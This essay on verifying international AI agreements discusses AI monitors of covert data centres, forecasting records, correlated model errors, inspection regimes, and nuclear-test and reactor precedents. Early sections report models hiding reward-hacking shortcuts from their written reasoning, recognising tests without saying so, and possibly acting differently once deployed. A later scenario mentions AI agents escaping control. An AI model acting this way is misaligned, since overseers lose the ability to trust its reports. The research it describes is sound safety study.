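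Trials can also mislead if the AI knows it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. A monitor with aims of its own might behave perfectly in trials and differently afterwards. Testers could reduce this risk by mixing test sites into the monitor's normal work for years, without telling its operators which sites were tests.

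### A record of forecasts

A monitor could also build a public record by making predictions that can be checked later. It might give a 70 per cent probability that a declared data centre will start a new hall by June, or an 85 per cent probability that an auditor will find fewer chips at a site than its owner reported. Testers can then calculate a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, counting an outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

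*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) scored three older models this way on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Claude Sonnet scored 0.161, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.182 and GPT-4o 0.183, while the combined forecast of the site's human users scored 0.084. On average, all three models gave "yes" too high a probability. A monitor with that bias would accuse too often, but governments could use its published record to correct for the bias.

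Some forecasts would have to stay secret at first because publishing them would alert the state concerned. The monitor's owner could publish a hash of each forecast immediately and the text a year later, which would prove that nobody had changed the text in between. The rules would have to require the owner to reveal every forecast, including those that proved wrong.

A track record for the monitor would mostly cover routine questions about construction, power and shipments, so good scores would give little reason to trust its judgement of a foreign leader's intentions.

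### Would a second monitor make the same mistakes?

A second monitor, built by another state, is useful against all four faults if it fails in different ways from the first. But language models often fail in the same ways. Kim and colleagues tested 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

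Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies built them. Better technology might therefore make each state's monitor more reliable but make checking it against another state's monitor less informative.

Spiro's three models came from different companies, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters and concludes that asking all three models is only slightly better than asking one. The comparison probably overstates the problem, because Spiro measures the models' errors on each question against the same outcome, and by that measure even two forecasters who always answered 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors. Still, Kim and colleagues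 found the same pattern with a different measure.

Spiro suggests several possible causes, without separating their effects: the companies train on much of the same public internet, use similar methods to make their models helpful, and build them on the same type of neural network. Monitors would also tend to resemble one another because few disguised data centres have been confirmed, so developers in two rival states might train on the same examples, using pictures from the same commercial satellites. If none of those examples included an underground cold store, both monitors might mistake one for a data centre.

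A second monitor's alarm can add much less evidence if it tends to make the same errors as the first. In the earlier example, one alarm raised the probability that B had a covert AGI project from 2 to 27 per cent. An alarm from a second monitor with the same accuracy and completely independent errors would raise it to 87 per cent. But if the second monitor repeated 60 per cent of the first one's false alarms and 95 per cent of its true ones, its alarm would raise the probability only to 37 per cent.

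Blind trials can measure how often two monitors make the same errors. If each wrongly flags 50 of the same 1,000 innocent sites and their errors are independent, about two or three sites should appear on both lists. If thirty do, a government should treat agreement between the monitors as little stronger evidence than an accusation from one of them.

States may have to accept a less accurate monitor to get an independent one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's result that a shared scoring method can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judges would. A state that already has access to an excellent monitor could gain more from a weaker one that uses different sensors, or from a team of human analysts, than from another excellent one trained on the same data.

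### A device that both sides can trust

Some evidence can only come from instruments inside the suspected state, and those instruments could also reveal the state's secrets. Nuclear disarmament inspectors face the same problem. A radiation detector can confirm that a container holds a warhead, but the full readings would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. Engineers therefore developed the "information barrier", a sealed device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed values and shows only a green or red light.

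The inspector then has to know that the host has not rigged the light, and the host has to know that the device does not store or transmit the readings. Opening the device after the measurement would reassure the inspector but could expose secrets still in its memory. A partial solution is to build ten identical devices. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine away to dismantle. If the host had rigged a single device, the inspector would have only a one-in-ten chance of using it, and if the host had rigged them all, the inspector would find out. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002 but never put it into regular use.

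Equipment that is adequate for guarding a country's own sites may be unsuitable for international inspection. According to a critique published by the Acronym Institute, the IAEA has often adopted seals developed for American domestic use with only minor changes. A domestic guard worries about thieves, but an international inspector also has to worry about the building's owner, who has much more time and money.

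If an AI monitor ran inside B's data centres, A would need to know that B was running the agreed model on real data, and B would need to know that the model sent out nothing except the agreed answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that could run only code that both sides had approved, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. It warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. It also suggests that an AI system trusted by both sides could one day examine secret work and report only whether it complied, though this would depend on favourable advances in AI.

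Software is easier to copy than a radiation detector but harder to inspect. Both governments can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same model, but nobody can read its billions of parameters to find out whether it contains a hidden bias. Restricting its output to "yes" or "no" would protect B's secrets but leave A with no evidence except the answer.

### Is the monitor's explanation evidence?

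If the monitor's explanation cites a sales record, officials can look it up, and the record is equally good evidence whoever found it. The monitor's account of how it reached its conclusion should barely change a government's confidence in that conclusion, because a mistaken or dishonest monitor could write an equally convincing account.

Modern AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can look for signs of intended misbehaviour in this text, but that some misbehaviour will escape notice and the method may be fragile.

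An accident at Google shows how training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn a high score without doing the task as intended) mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning as well. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent. But the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, so by the end someone relying on the written reasoning would have missed more than a third of them.

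Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent during the run, so the model had not become more honest or better behaved. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change in discussion. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply to larger systems. Google's evidence on deliberate sabotage is more reassuring. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not undermine safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so.

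A government would want to know how developers had trained the monitor before giving its reasoning any weight. If they had rewarded it for explanations that officials found persuasive, it might have learned to give those instead of disclosing its actual reasons. Signed training records could help settle the question, but the monitor's owner might not want to share them.

Written reasoning may also become less complete as models improve. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions that many ways of monitoring AI are new, with limits that researchers poorly understand, and that some of the most useful could degrade.

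Another approach is to use interpretability research to examine the activity inside the model. Researchers once hoped to explain a model's mechanisms completely. Lindsey (3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from that aim towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). According to Lindsey, explaining a model completely has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into ordinary language is proving feasible. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though its team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

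Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one of these translators. One language model turns a pattern of internal activity into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the original pattern from the description alone. The researchers trained the two together to make the reconstruction as close to the original as possible, so the description has to contain information about the pattern. However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, and the researchers used other methods to confirm what they found in Claude Opus 4.6.

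Such tools could give investigators good reason to look further, for instance if they suggested that a monitor could tell when it was being tested. They cannot yet show that a monitor is honest. They also require access to the model's internal activity, which A might refuse to give B for fear of revealing how its monitor works.

### Which claims could stand without the monitor?

A government doesn't need to trust the monitor about a claim that people can establish from evidence the monitor neither produced nor altered. Analysts can count the cooling units in a commercial satellite image. Auditors can compare a factory's sales with the chips at declared sites, and investigators can question an engineer who says he worked on a secret training run. In each case the monitor has only told them where to look. These methods could establish that B has a large undeclared data centre. With records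 or witnesses from inside, they might also establish that B had carried out forbidden training.

If the monitor has combined thousands of weak signs, such as job advertisements, travel and small changes in electricity use, human analysts may be unable to repeat its calculation of the overall probability. They would have to rely on its performance in trials and its track record. A figure such as "95 per cent" should therefore carry much less weight than the two or three pieces of evidence that people can check, at least until the monitor has a long record of similar judgements.

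A government has to trust the monitor most when it reports nothing. Investigators can check an accusation by examining one site, but to check that the monitor has missed nothing, they would have to examine everything it cleared. If they found no hidden data centre in a random sample of 300 from 100,000 cleared buildings, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the monitor had missed fewer than 1,000. If only one site were hidden, they would have to recheck 95,000 buildings to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. A government that did not trust its monitor would do better to count chips at the factories that make them and work out from that the most B could have hidden.

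## How could states check the accusation for themselves?

In 2026 governments used jointly owned sensors to help judge an accusation of secret nuclear testing. On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, the US under-secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Both countries have signed but not ratified the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time Washington had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory.

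DiNanno said that China had hidden the test by "decoupling", or setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the time as 9:18 GMT and the magnitude as about 2.75. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the reading came from a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site.

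China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington had made it up as a pretext for resuming its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test its weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A motive to accuse China doesn't make the accusation false, but it gave other governments a good reason to look at the data themselves.

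### What a detection limit can settle

The CTBTO (2026), which runs the treaty's monitoring network, replied on the day Yeaw spoke that it had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time he gave. Its network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far below that level. It could not assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

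NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, did its own analysis and found a small signal from the Lop Nur region. The waves that squeeze and stretch the ground were strong compared with those that shake it from side to side. Explosions often produce that pattern, but earthquakes can show it too, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

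Other governments could tell from the 500-tonne figure which claims the network could test. On 6 February the CTBTO had said that it detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion. That would have been strong evidence against an undisguised test of 2,000 tonnes but almost none against a small or muffled one, so it should not have been read as an acquittal. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists three remaining possibilities: the explosion was below the network's threshold, the data centre missed it, or there was no explosion.

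Seismologists could then argue about how large an explosion the signal could represent. Ben Dando of NORSAR told Brumfiel that a magnitude of 2.75 would normally mean an explosion of perhaps tens of tonnes, but that a large cavity could hide hundreds of tonnes or even a thousand. Liang reports that the most effective decoupling on record, in a salt dome, made an explosion look 70 times smaller, while hard rock would probably allow a factor of 20 to 40. At a factor of 20, a 1,000-tonne explosion would look like 50 tonnes. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the site suitable for decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's earlier tests there took place in granite and other rock.

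Other open evidence helped little. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one group of tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change, but China could have used another part of the site or left nothing visible on the surface. Yeaw described a single explosion, which fits poorly with two events estimated to be about 60 kilometres apart. But positions calculated from such faint signals can be badly wrong.

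The American wording also shifted. On 17 February Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion. Six days later he called it "a probable explosion", according to Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). On Sherman Kent's proposed scale, "probable" would mean a likelihood of about 75 per cent. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether Washington had intelligence beyond the seismic readings, so other governments could not know whether they had all the evidence.

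The CTBTO shares its data and leaves its member states to judge what the data show. Norwegian seismologists could therefore examine the signal without trusting either Washington or Beijing, but nobody had the authority to settle the dispute. A shared AI monitor with a stated detection limit would probably leave governments in the same position if one state accused another of hiding 5,000 H100-equivalents, which satellites might well miss. Governments would know that a lack of detection proved little, and they would still need a way to look inside the building.

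Closer sensors would have lowered the limit. Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows to its own test site in Nevada. In September the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its methods for detecting decoupled explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). That may help with future suspicious signals, but the 2020 readings came from distant stations.

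### Rights that states seldom use

Arms-control treaties usually let a state ask questions before it demands access. If the accused state answers evasively, other members may be able to send inspectors. The procedures differ mainly in how quickly inspectors can arrive and who can stop them.

| Procedure | Speed | What can stop it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | An answer within 48 hours under the test-ban treaty, or ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Nothing, but the accused may simply deny everything | In 2021, 45 states questioned Russia about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own |
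| IAEA special inspection | No fixed deadline | The accused state can refuse entry | Romania invited one in 1992, and North Korea refused one in 1993 |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | 12 hours' notice, then up to 108 hours before inspectors get inside the site | A vote against it by three-quarters of the executive council | No state requested one in the convention's first 25 years |
| Test-ban on-site inspection | Inspectors arrive within six days of the request | Fewer than 30 votes in favour on a council of 51 | Unavailable until the treaty enters into force |

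A clarification request rarely changes a determined denial, but it can commit the accused to a specific explanation. If B replies that its warehouse is a cold store, inspectors know what they should find there, and B cannot easily claim later that it is a cryptocurrency mine.

The test-ban voting rule would favour the accused state, while the chemical weapons rule would favour the accuser. To block a test-ban inspection, B would need 22 of the 51 council members to vote against it or abstain. To block a chemical weapons inspection, it would need 31 of 41 members to vote against it. A country with many trading partners might persuade 22 members, but would be very unlikely to persuade 31. Neither rule would suit a council of only A and B, because the accused would hold half the votes. Their agreement would have to list findings that trigger an inspection automatically.

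Although the rules make a challenge inspection hard to block, states have not requested one. The United States has accused Russia of keeping an undeclared chemical weapons programme but has not asked for an inspection. An accuser has to name a place, which may expose its sources, and it risks public embarrassment if inspectors find nothing. It may also expect a demand to inspect its own sites in return. The IAEA has been cautious too. It never demanded a special inspection in Syria, even though Syria refused follow-up visits after inspectors found traces of uranium at a site that Israel had bombed in 2007.

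IAEA inspectors much more often use a less confrontational power. Many states have accepted an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit certain places at 24 hours' notice, without implying that anyone has cheated. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could similarly visit randomly chosen sites every month. A could then have a suspicious warehouse checked as part of the routine, with much less diplomatic risk.

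None of the test-ban treaty's inspection powers was available for Lop Nur. The treaty enters into force only when 44 listed states have all ratified it, and the CTBTO says nine have not. Even if it had been in force, an inspection area may be no more than 50 kilometres across, too small to cover both positions the CTBTO gave. Inspectors look for argon-37, a radioactive gas that underground nuclear explosions produce, but half of it decays every 35 days, so almost none would be left after six years. They would have to drill for longer-lived debris instead, and would need to know where to drill.

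### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

American inspectors once gained access to a suspected nuclear site in North Korea. In 1994 the country had agreed to freeze the programme that produced plutonium for weapons. By 1998 American intelligence agencies were watching a large excavation at Kumchang-ri, north-west of North Korea's main nuclear centre. They suspected it would house a reactor or a plant for separating plutonium, and the press reported this that August.

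North Korea denied it and at first asked for $300 million to let Americans look. The two governments reached a deal in March 1999. Washington provided food aid, though it denied paying for access. In May an American team spent several days at the site and found a large network of unfinished, empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained no reactor or separation plant, finished or under construction. It judged the tunnels the wrong size and shape for a reactor and poorly designed for a separation plant, but said that North Korea could adapt them with substantial changes. A second team found nothing more incriminating in May 2000.

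The satellites had correctly shown a big underground project, but analysts had misjudged its purpose. The visits corrected that mistake and kept the 1994 agreement in force for a time. They revealed less about what North Korea was doing elsewhere. By then it was also seeking equipment to enrich uranium, a separate route to a bomb, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges.

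About nine months passed between the press reports and the first visit. North Korea would have had trouble removing a reactor unnoticed under American satellite surveillance, and it couldn't remove the evidence provided by the shape of the tunnels. Inspectors at an empty hall in state B could use similar evidence. A cold store doesn't need hundreds of thick power cables or cooling-water pipes to every rack, so B would have to explain why it had installed them.

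### What inspectors could examine at an AI site

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that declared data centres are doing only what their owners report, and that nobody has a large stock of chips elsewhere. A covert AGI project could therefore run in a secret data centre or as an unreported job inside a declared one.

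The simplest evidence in a secret building would be the chips. The draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites. If inspectors counted 17, they would have proved a breach without knowing what the chips had computed. They could also compare serial numbers with factory records to find out who had bought the chips and whether more were missing.

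Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the draft's limit for a training run. But 16 chips fit into two servers, and no inspectorate could search every office in a city for two servers. A challenge inspection is most useful for a large site that sales records, whistleblowers or intelligence work have already revealed.

A declared building poses a different problem, because the owner may have 100,000 chips there legally. Scher and colleagues propose keeping inspectors there continuously and installing tamper-proof cameras and meters for power, heat and network traffic. The owner would also declare what the chips were doing, and inspectors would re-run some of that work to check the declaration.

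Inspectors could check the owner's training logs by re-running parts of the training. During training, the owner logs each stage of the work and saves a copy of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors choose some intervals at random. They load the copy from the start of each chosen interval onto computers that both sides trust, repeat the logged work, and compare the result with the copy from the end. A false log should produce a mismatch larger than the small numerical differences that AI chips normally cause. If the owner had falsified the logs for 2 per cent of the intervals, checking 150 random intervals would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of testing at least one false one.

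This test cannot reveal a job that the owner left out of the log. Baker and colleagues therefore propose measuring power use to estimate how much computing the chips did in total, then checking that the logged work adds up to that amount. The measurement would have to be very precise. On the assumptions used earlier for an H100's speed, 2,000 chips, or 2 per cent of a 100,000-chip site, could pass MIRI's limit in about a week. An inspector whose power estimate was accurate only to within 5 per cent could miss that run. The higher limit in other proposals would be much easier to police, since the same 2,000 chips would need about 20 years to reach it.

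Some checks are simpler. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting owners to slow network cables, which inspectors can examine directly. Such cables are usually enough for running a finished model but would make large-scale training impractical. Scher and colleagues' draft would also allow medium-sized training runs that use only approved methods. If inspectors found an unfamiliar algorithm in one, that would suggest somebody had been doing forbidden research.

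Inspectors could also interview engineers, technicians and electricians separately and compare their accounts. Even an electrician who doesn't know what a model is for could say when the power came on. Baker and colleagues consider interviews fairly simple to introduce, but their value depends on how well the people interviewed can lie. A state could coach its staff, send the best-informed ones away or threaten their families, so consistent answers would be weak evidence of innocence. A contradiction about dates or deliveries would be more useful, because inspectors could check it against records.

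Most of the equipment is not ready. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around devices built into chips or attached to them until engineers have developed and tested them much further. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues rate rules on data centre computation as unverifiable if governments introduced them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. That effort would include installing special monitoring hardware and building a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could analyse secret data without revealing it.

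MIRI's draft proposes a cruder method for the years before that equipment exists. If the agreement's technical body could not tell whether chips were doing forbidden work, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. A shutdown would be easy to verify but very expensive for an owner with thousands of paying customers, so governments would be under pressure to accept weaker checks.

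### What a clean inspection would leave open

Suppose the monitor's alarm has raised the probability that B has a covert project to 27 per cent, as in the earlier example, and that any such project must be in the warehouse the monitor named. If inspectors arrive quickly enough to find 95 per cent of real projects, a clean result lowers the probability to about 2 per cent. If B has had months to prepare and inspectors would find only 30 per cent, the same clean result lowers it only to about 20 per cent, which should barely reassure A.

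The project could also be at another site, as North Korea's uranium work was. If 7 of the 27 percentage points represent that possibility, even a clean result from the quick inspection would leave the probability at about 10 per cent. A clean inspection is therefore good evidence about the building inspected but much weaker evidence about the whole country. Harack and colleagues list the difficulty of proving such a negative among the main challenges of verification.

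A delay before inspection helps a violator more in AI than in most fields. Staff could erase logs in minutes. Moving 100,000 chips would take much longer and might be visible from above, but a trained model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up only two terabytes. It fits on a portable drive, so inspectors could seal every machine in the building and still miss it.

How long inspectors would have depends on the limit. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass MIRI's limit in about three and a half hours, before any foreign inspector could enter the building. Under the higher limit, the same run would last for months, so an inspection on the chemical weapons timetable of about five days might well interrupt it. A delay like the one at Kumchang-ri would give B time to finish training and empty the building. Daley observes that an agreement "provides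 information, not a warning" if it detects a run only after somebody has trained and copied the model. He wants monitoring during training and a rapid procedure for challenges.

B might also refuse entry. Baker and colleagues suggest that other states could presume that a refusal signals a violation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach. How much a refusal should count depends on how often innocent states also refuse. If 80 per cent of guilty states refuse inspections and 40 per cent of innocent ones do, a refusal raises A's estimate from 27 to 42 per cent. If a treaty makes inspections so normal that only 8 per cent of innocent states refuse, a refusal raises it to 79 per cent. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors misled governments partly because they assumed that a state with nothing to hide would cooperate.

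### How better monitoring can reduce access

Even an innocent state may have secrets to protect from inspectors. B might also use the data centre that A wants to inspect to process intelligence reports and design weapons, and B's companies might keep their most valuable models there. Daley draws on the work of Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it in a later war. If any access sufficient to reassure A would also endanger B, the two may be unable to agree on an inspection.

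Some technologies are harder to check than others. Daley cites a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos and biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and has an obvious purpose, so satellites can count silos without anyone going inside. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who examines it may learn commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. A large AI data centre is as visible as a silo, but like a fermenter it can be used for both harmless and dangerous purposes.

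The history of Lop Nur gives China some reason for caution. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2026), contacts between senior nuclear scientists began in the late 1970s and led to visits by American weapons scientists and intelligence staff to nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities. The visitors gathered information about the geology and depth of China's test tunnels, and the United States later found it useful. Such information can help seismologists verify a test ban, but it can also help a rival assess China's weapons.

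China also appears to treat knowledge of detection as sensitive. It has held Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who studied North Korea's nuclear tests, since November 2024 and plans to try him for spying, according to AsiaOne's *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests* (2026). His supporters say he used public data, and his wife says officials have questioned him about this work more than 100 times. An adviser to the family believes China wants his expertise to get better at concealing tests. Nobody outside the Chinese government can confirm that motive, but an expert on detection would know what a hidden test has to avoid.

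Daley argues that better monitoring can make this worse. B fears that inspectors will learn its secrets, so it restricts what they can see. A is then less sure that B is complying, and opponents of the agreement in A cite that doubt to demand more access, which increases B's fear of espionage. AI speeds up this cycle because it can infer more from the same records. Records of chip failures might reveal how reliable B's computers would be in a war, and a series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments. B also has to consider what A's future AI systems could learn from data that A has already stored.

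Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification describes the role of domestic opponents. Because the acceptable level of doubt is a political choice, some politicians exploit the uncertainty. Daley's example is decoupling, the technique DiNanno accused China of using, which does weaken a seismic signal. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed conditions that made decoupling easy and treated any possible evasion as disqualifying, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and how much a cheater would lose if caught. Opponents of an AI agreement could treat every conceivable hidden cluster the same way.

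Daley explains persuasively how a negotiation could fail, but doesn't show that it must. Inspectors can sometimes get the answer they need without seeing the secret. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stood at the gates of former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factories. Scher and colleagues see a parallel in measuring power, heat and network traffic from outside a data centre, though they doubt that this would be enough to rule out forbidden training. Their draft would also give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated checks there, which would give a state a strong reason to put a covert project in one of those sites.

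China's reported behaviour since February doesn't entirely fit the argument either. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had been holding quiet talks with China about its growing arsenal, amid doubts about its compliance with the test ban (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026). In October CNN reported that the two countries were discussing visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, and that China had raised the idea first (CNA, *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites*, 2026). The discussions were preliminary and informal but also covered possible visits to test sites (the Chinese news site 观察者网, *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性*, 2026). Neither government had confirmed the report when these articles appeared. A visit in which each side chooses what to show is much less intrusive than an inspection of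 a place the other side names.

Daley's main remedy is what he calls "filterability". Engineers would design monitoring to answer the agreed question and reveal as little else as possible, and B could check what the system had collected, kept and disclosed. Before the system was used, testers would try to extract B's secrets by asking it many questions and combining the answers with other data. Daley cites research that reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that the approach would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. Filterability would help most at declared data centres, where engineers could install the equipment beforehand. An inspector in an undeclared building would see whatever was there, though B could cover unrelated equipment and let the inspector pick a few rooms at random.

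He also proposes checking claims about evasion before politicians can exploit them. A panel that both governments trust would test possible methods of cheating, keep the details secret and publish how likely each method was to succeed. If an opponent then said B could easily hide 10,000 chips, A's government could point to an estimate that B's experts had helped to produce. The panel would be useless if either side distrusted its members or feared they would pass on what they learned.

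Both remedies would be easier to introduce before an accusation than during one. Daley bases his proposal on the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the test-ban treaty's monitoring system. AI is changing too quickly for that timetable, so he recommends short rounds of tests that governments, companies and independent scientists could start without a treaty. In one test, A and B could each hide a known number of chips on their own territory and invite the other's inspectors to find them, then compare how many chips the inspectors found with how much else they learned.

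## What would governments do before the facts are settled?

Even a quick inspection would take days to arrange, and state B could refuse it. Meanwhile, other governments would have to act on little more than the AI monitor's report. The closest evidence of how they would behave comes from exercises in which American officials and analysts acted out AI crises, and from 2007, when two allied governments studied the same photographs of a secret nuclear reactor and made opposite decisions.

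### Acting out a crisis

RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI". In each, 10 to 16 people play the senior officials who advise the president on national security. They respond to a crisis, learn how it has developed, and respond again.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario that opens with something close to a monitor's accusation. US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

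The participants' advice depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. Participants also disagreed about how much time was left, because they defined AGI differently.

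This disagreement was about what AGI would do for its owner, so more proof of the Chinese programme would not have ended it. Experts are divided on that too. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely disarm or invade a nuclear power, because the defender could use submarines, decoys and random movements, and the attacker could never test its plan. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think that a state with sole control of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon's argument is strongest for the first few years after AGI arrives, because new weapons take time to build even if an AI designs them quickly. A minister who accepted it would have less reason to take drastic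 action on a doubtful alarm.

The participants also had to judge technical claims that they could not check. China's deadline implied that AGI was possible within a year, and the American company had a reason to exaggerate because it wanted help. The participants concluded that the government needed its own way to assess such claims quickly. Ministers would face a similar problem if a monitor found 100,000 hidden chips, because they would still need to know how close those chips could bring B to AGI.

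*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a simulated crisis in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody at first knows who is responsible. Participants said that if China was behind the attack, it was an act of war, and the United States should try to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They would want China in a broad coalition if terrorists were responsible, and would need its help at once to lock down computer networks if the culprit was an AI that had escaped human control. They did not think the government could mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

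A week later in the scenario, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. A government that had already mobilised against China would have antagonised the country whose help it now needed. They therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive options. After a monitor's accusation, state A could likewise order more satellite images, protect its own AI companies against theft and put inspectors on standby before deciding whether B is guilty.

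The exercises are better evidence of what officials would argue about than of what they would do. Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, counts 52 runs across nine scenarios and describes their aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Of the 50 participants in the four Robot Insurgency runs, only 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those took part in the same run. The participants did not need to prepare and would not face a real war if they were wrong. They all played Americans, so there was no Chinese team to react to their choices. The intelligence in Two Moonshots came from human agencies, so its runs did not test whether people would believe a machine.

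### One reactor, two decisions

In April 2007 Israeli officials showed the Bush administration dozens of photographs taken inside and outside a building at Al Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President Bush to bomb it. American analysts had been watching the building since 2005 but could not work out its purpose from above. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), an intelligence official explained that it had no visible cooling system, heavy ventilation or large electricity supply. Thin outer walls and a false roof hid a shape much like that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. To confirm that the photographs showed the same building, analysts matched its windows, doors and other openings with those in satellite images.

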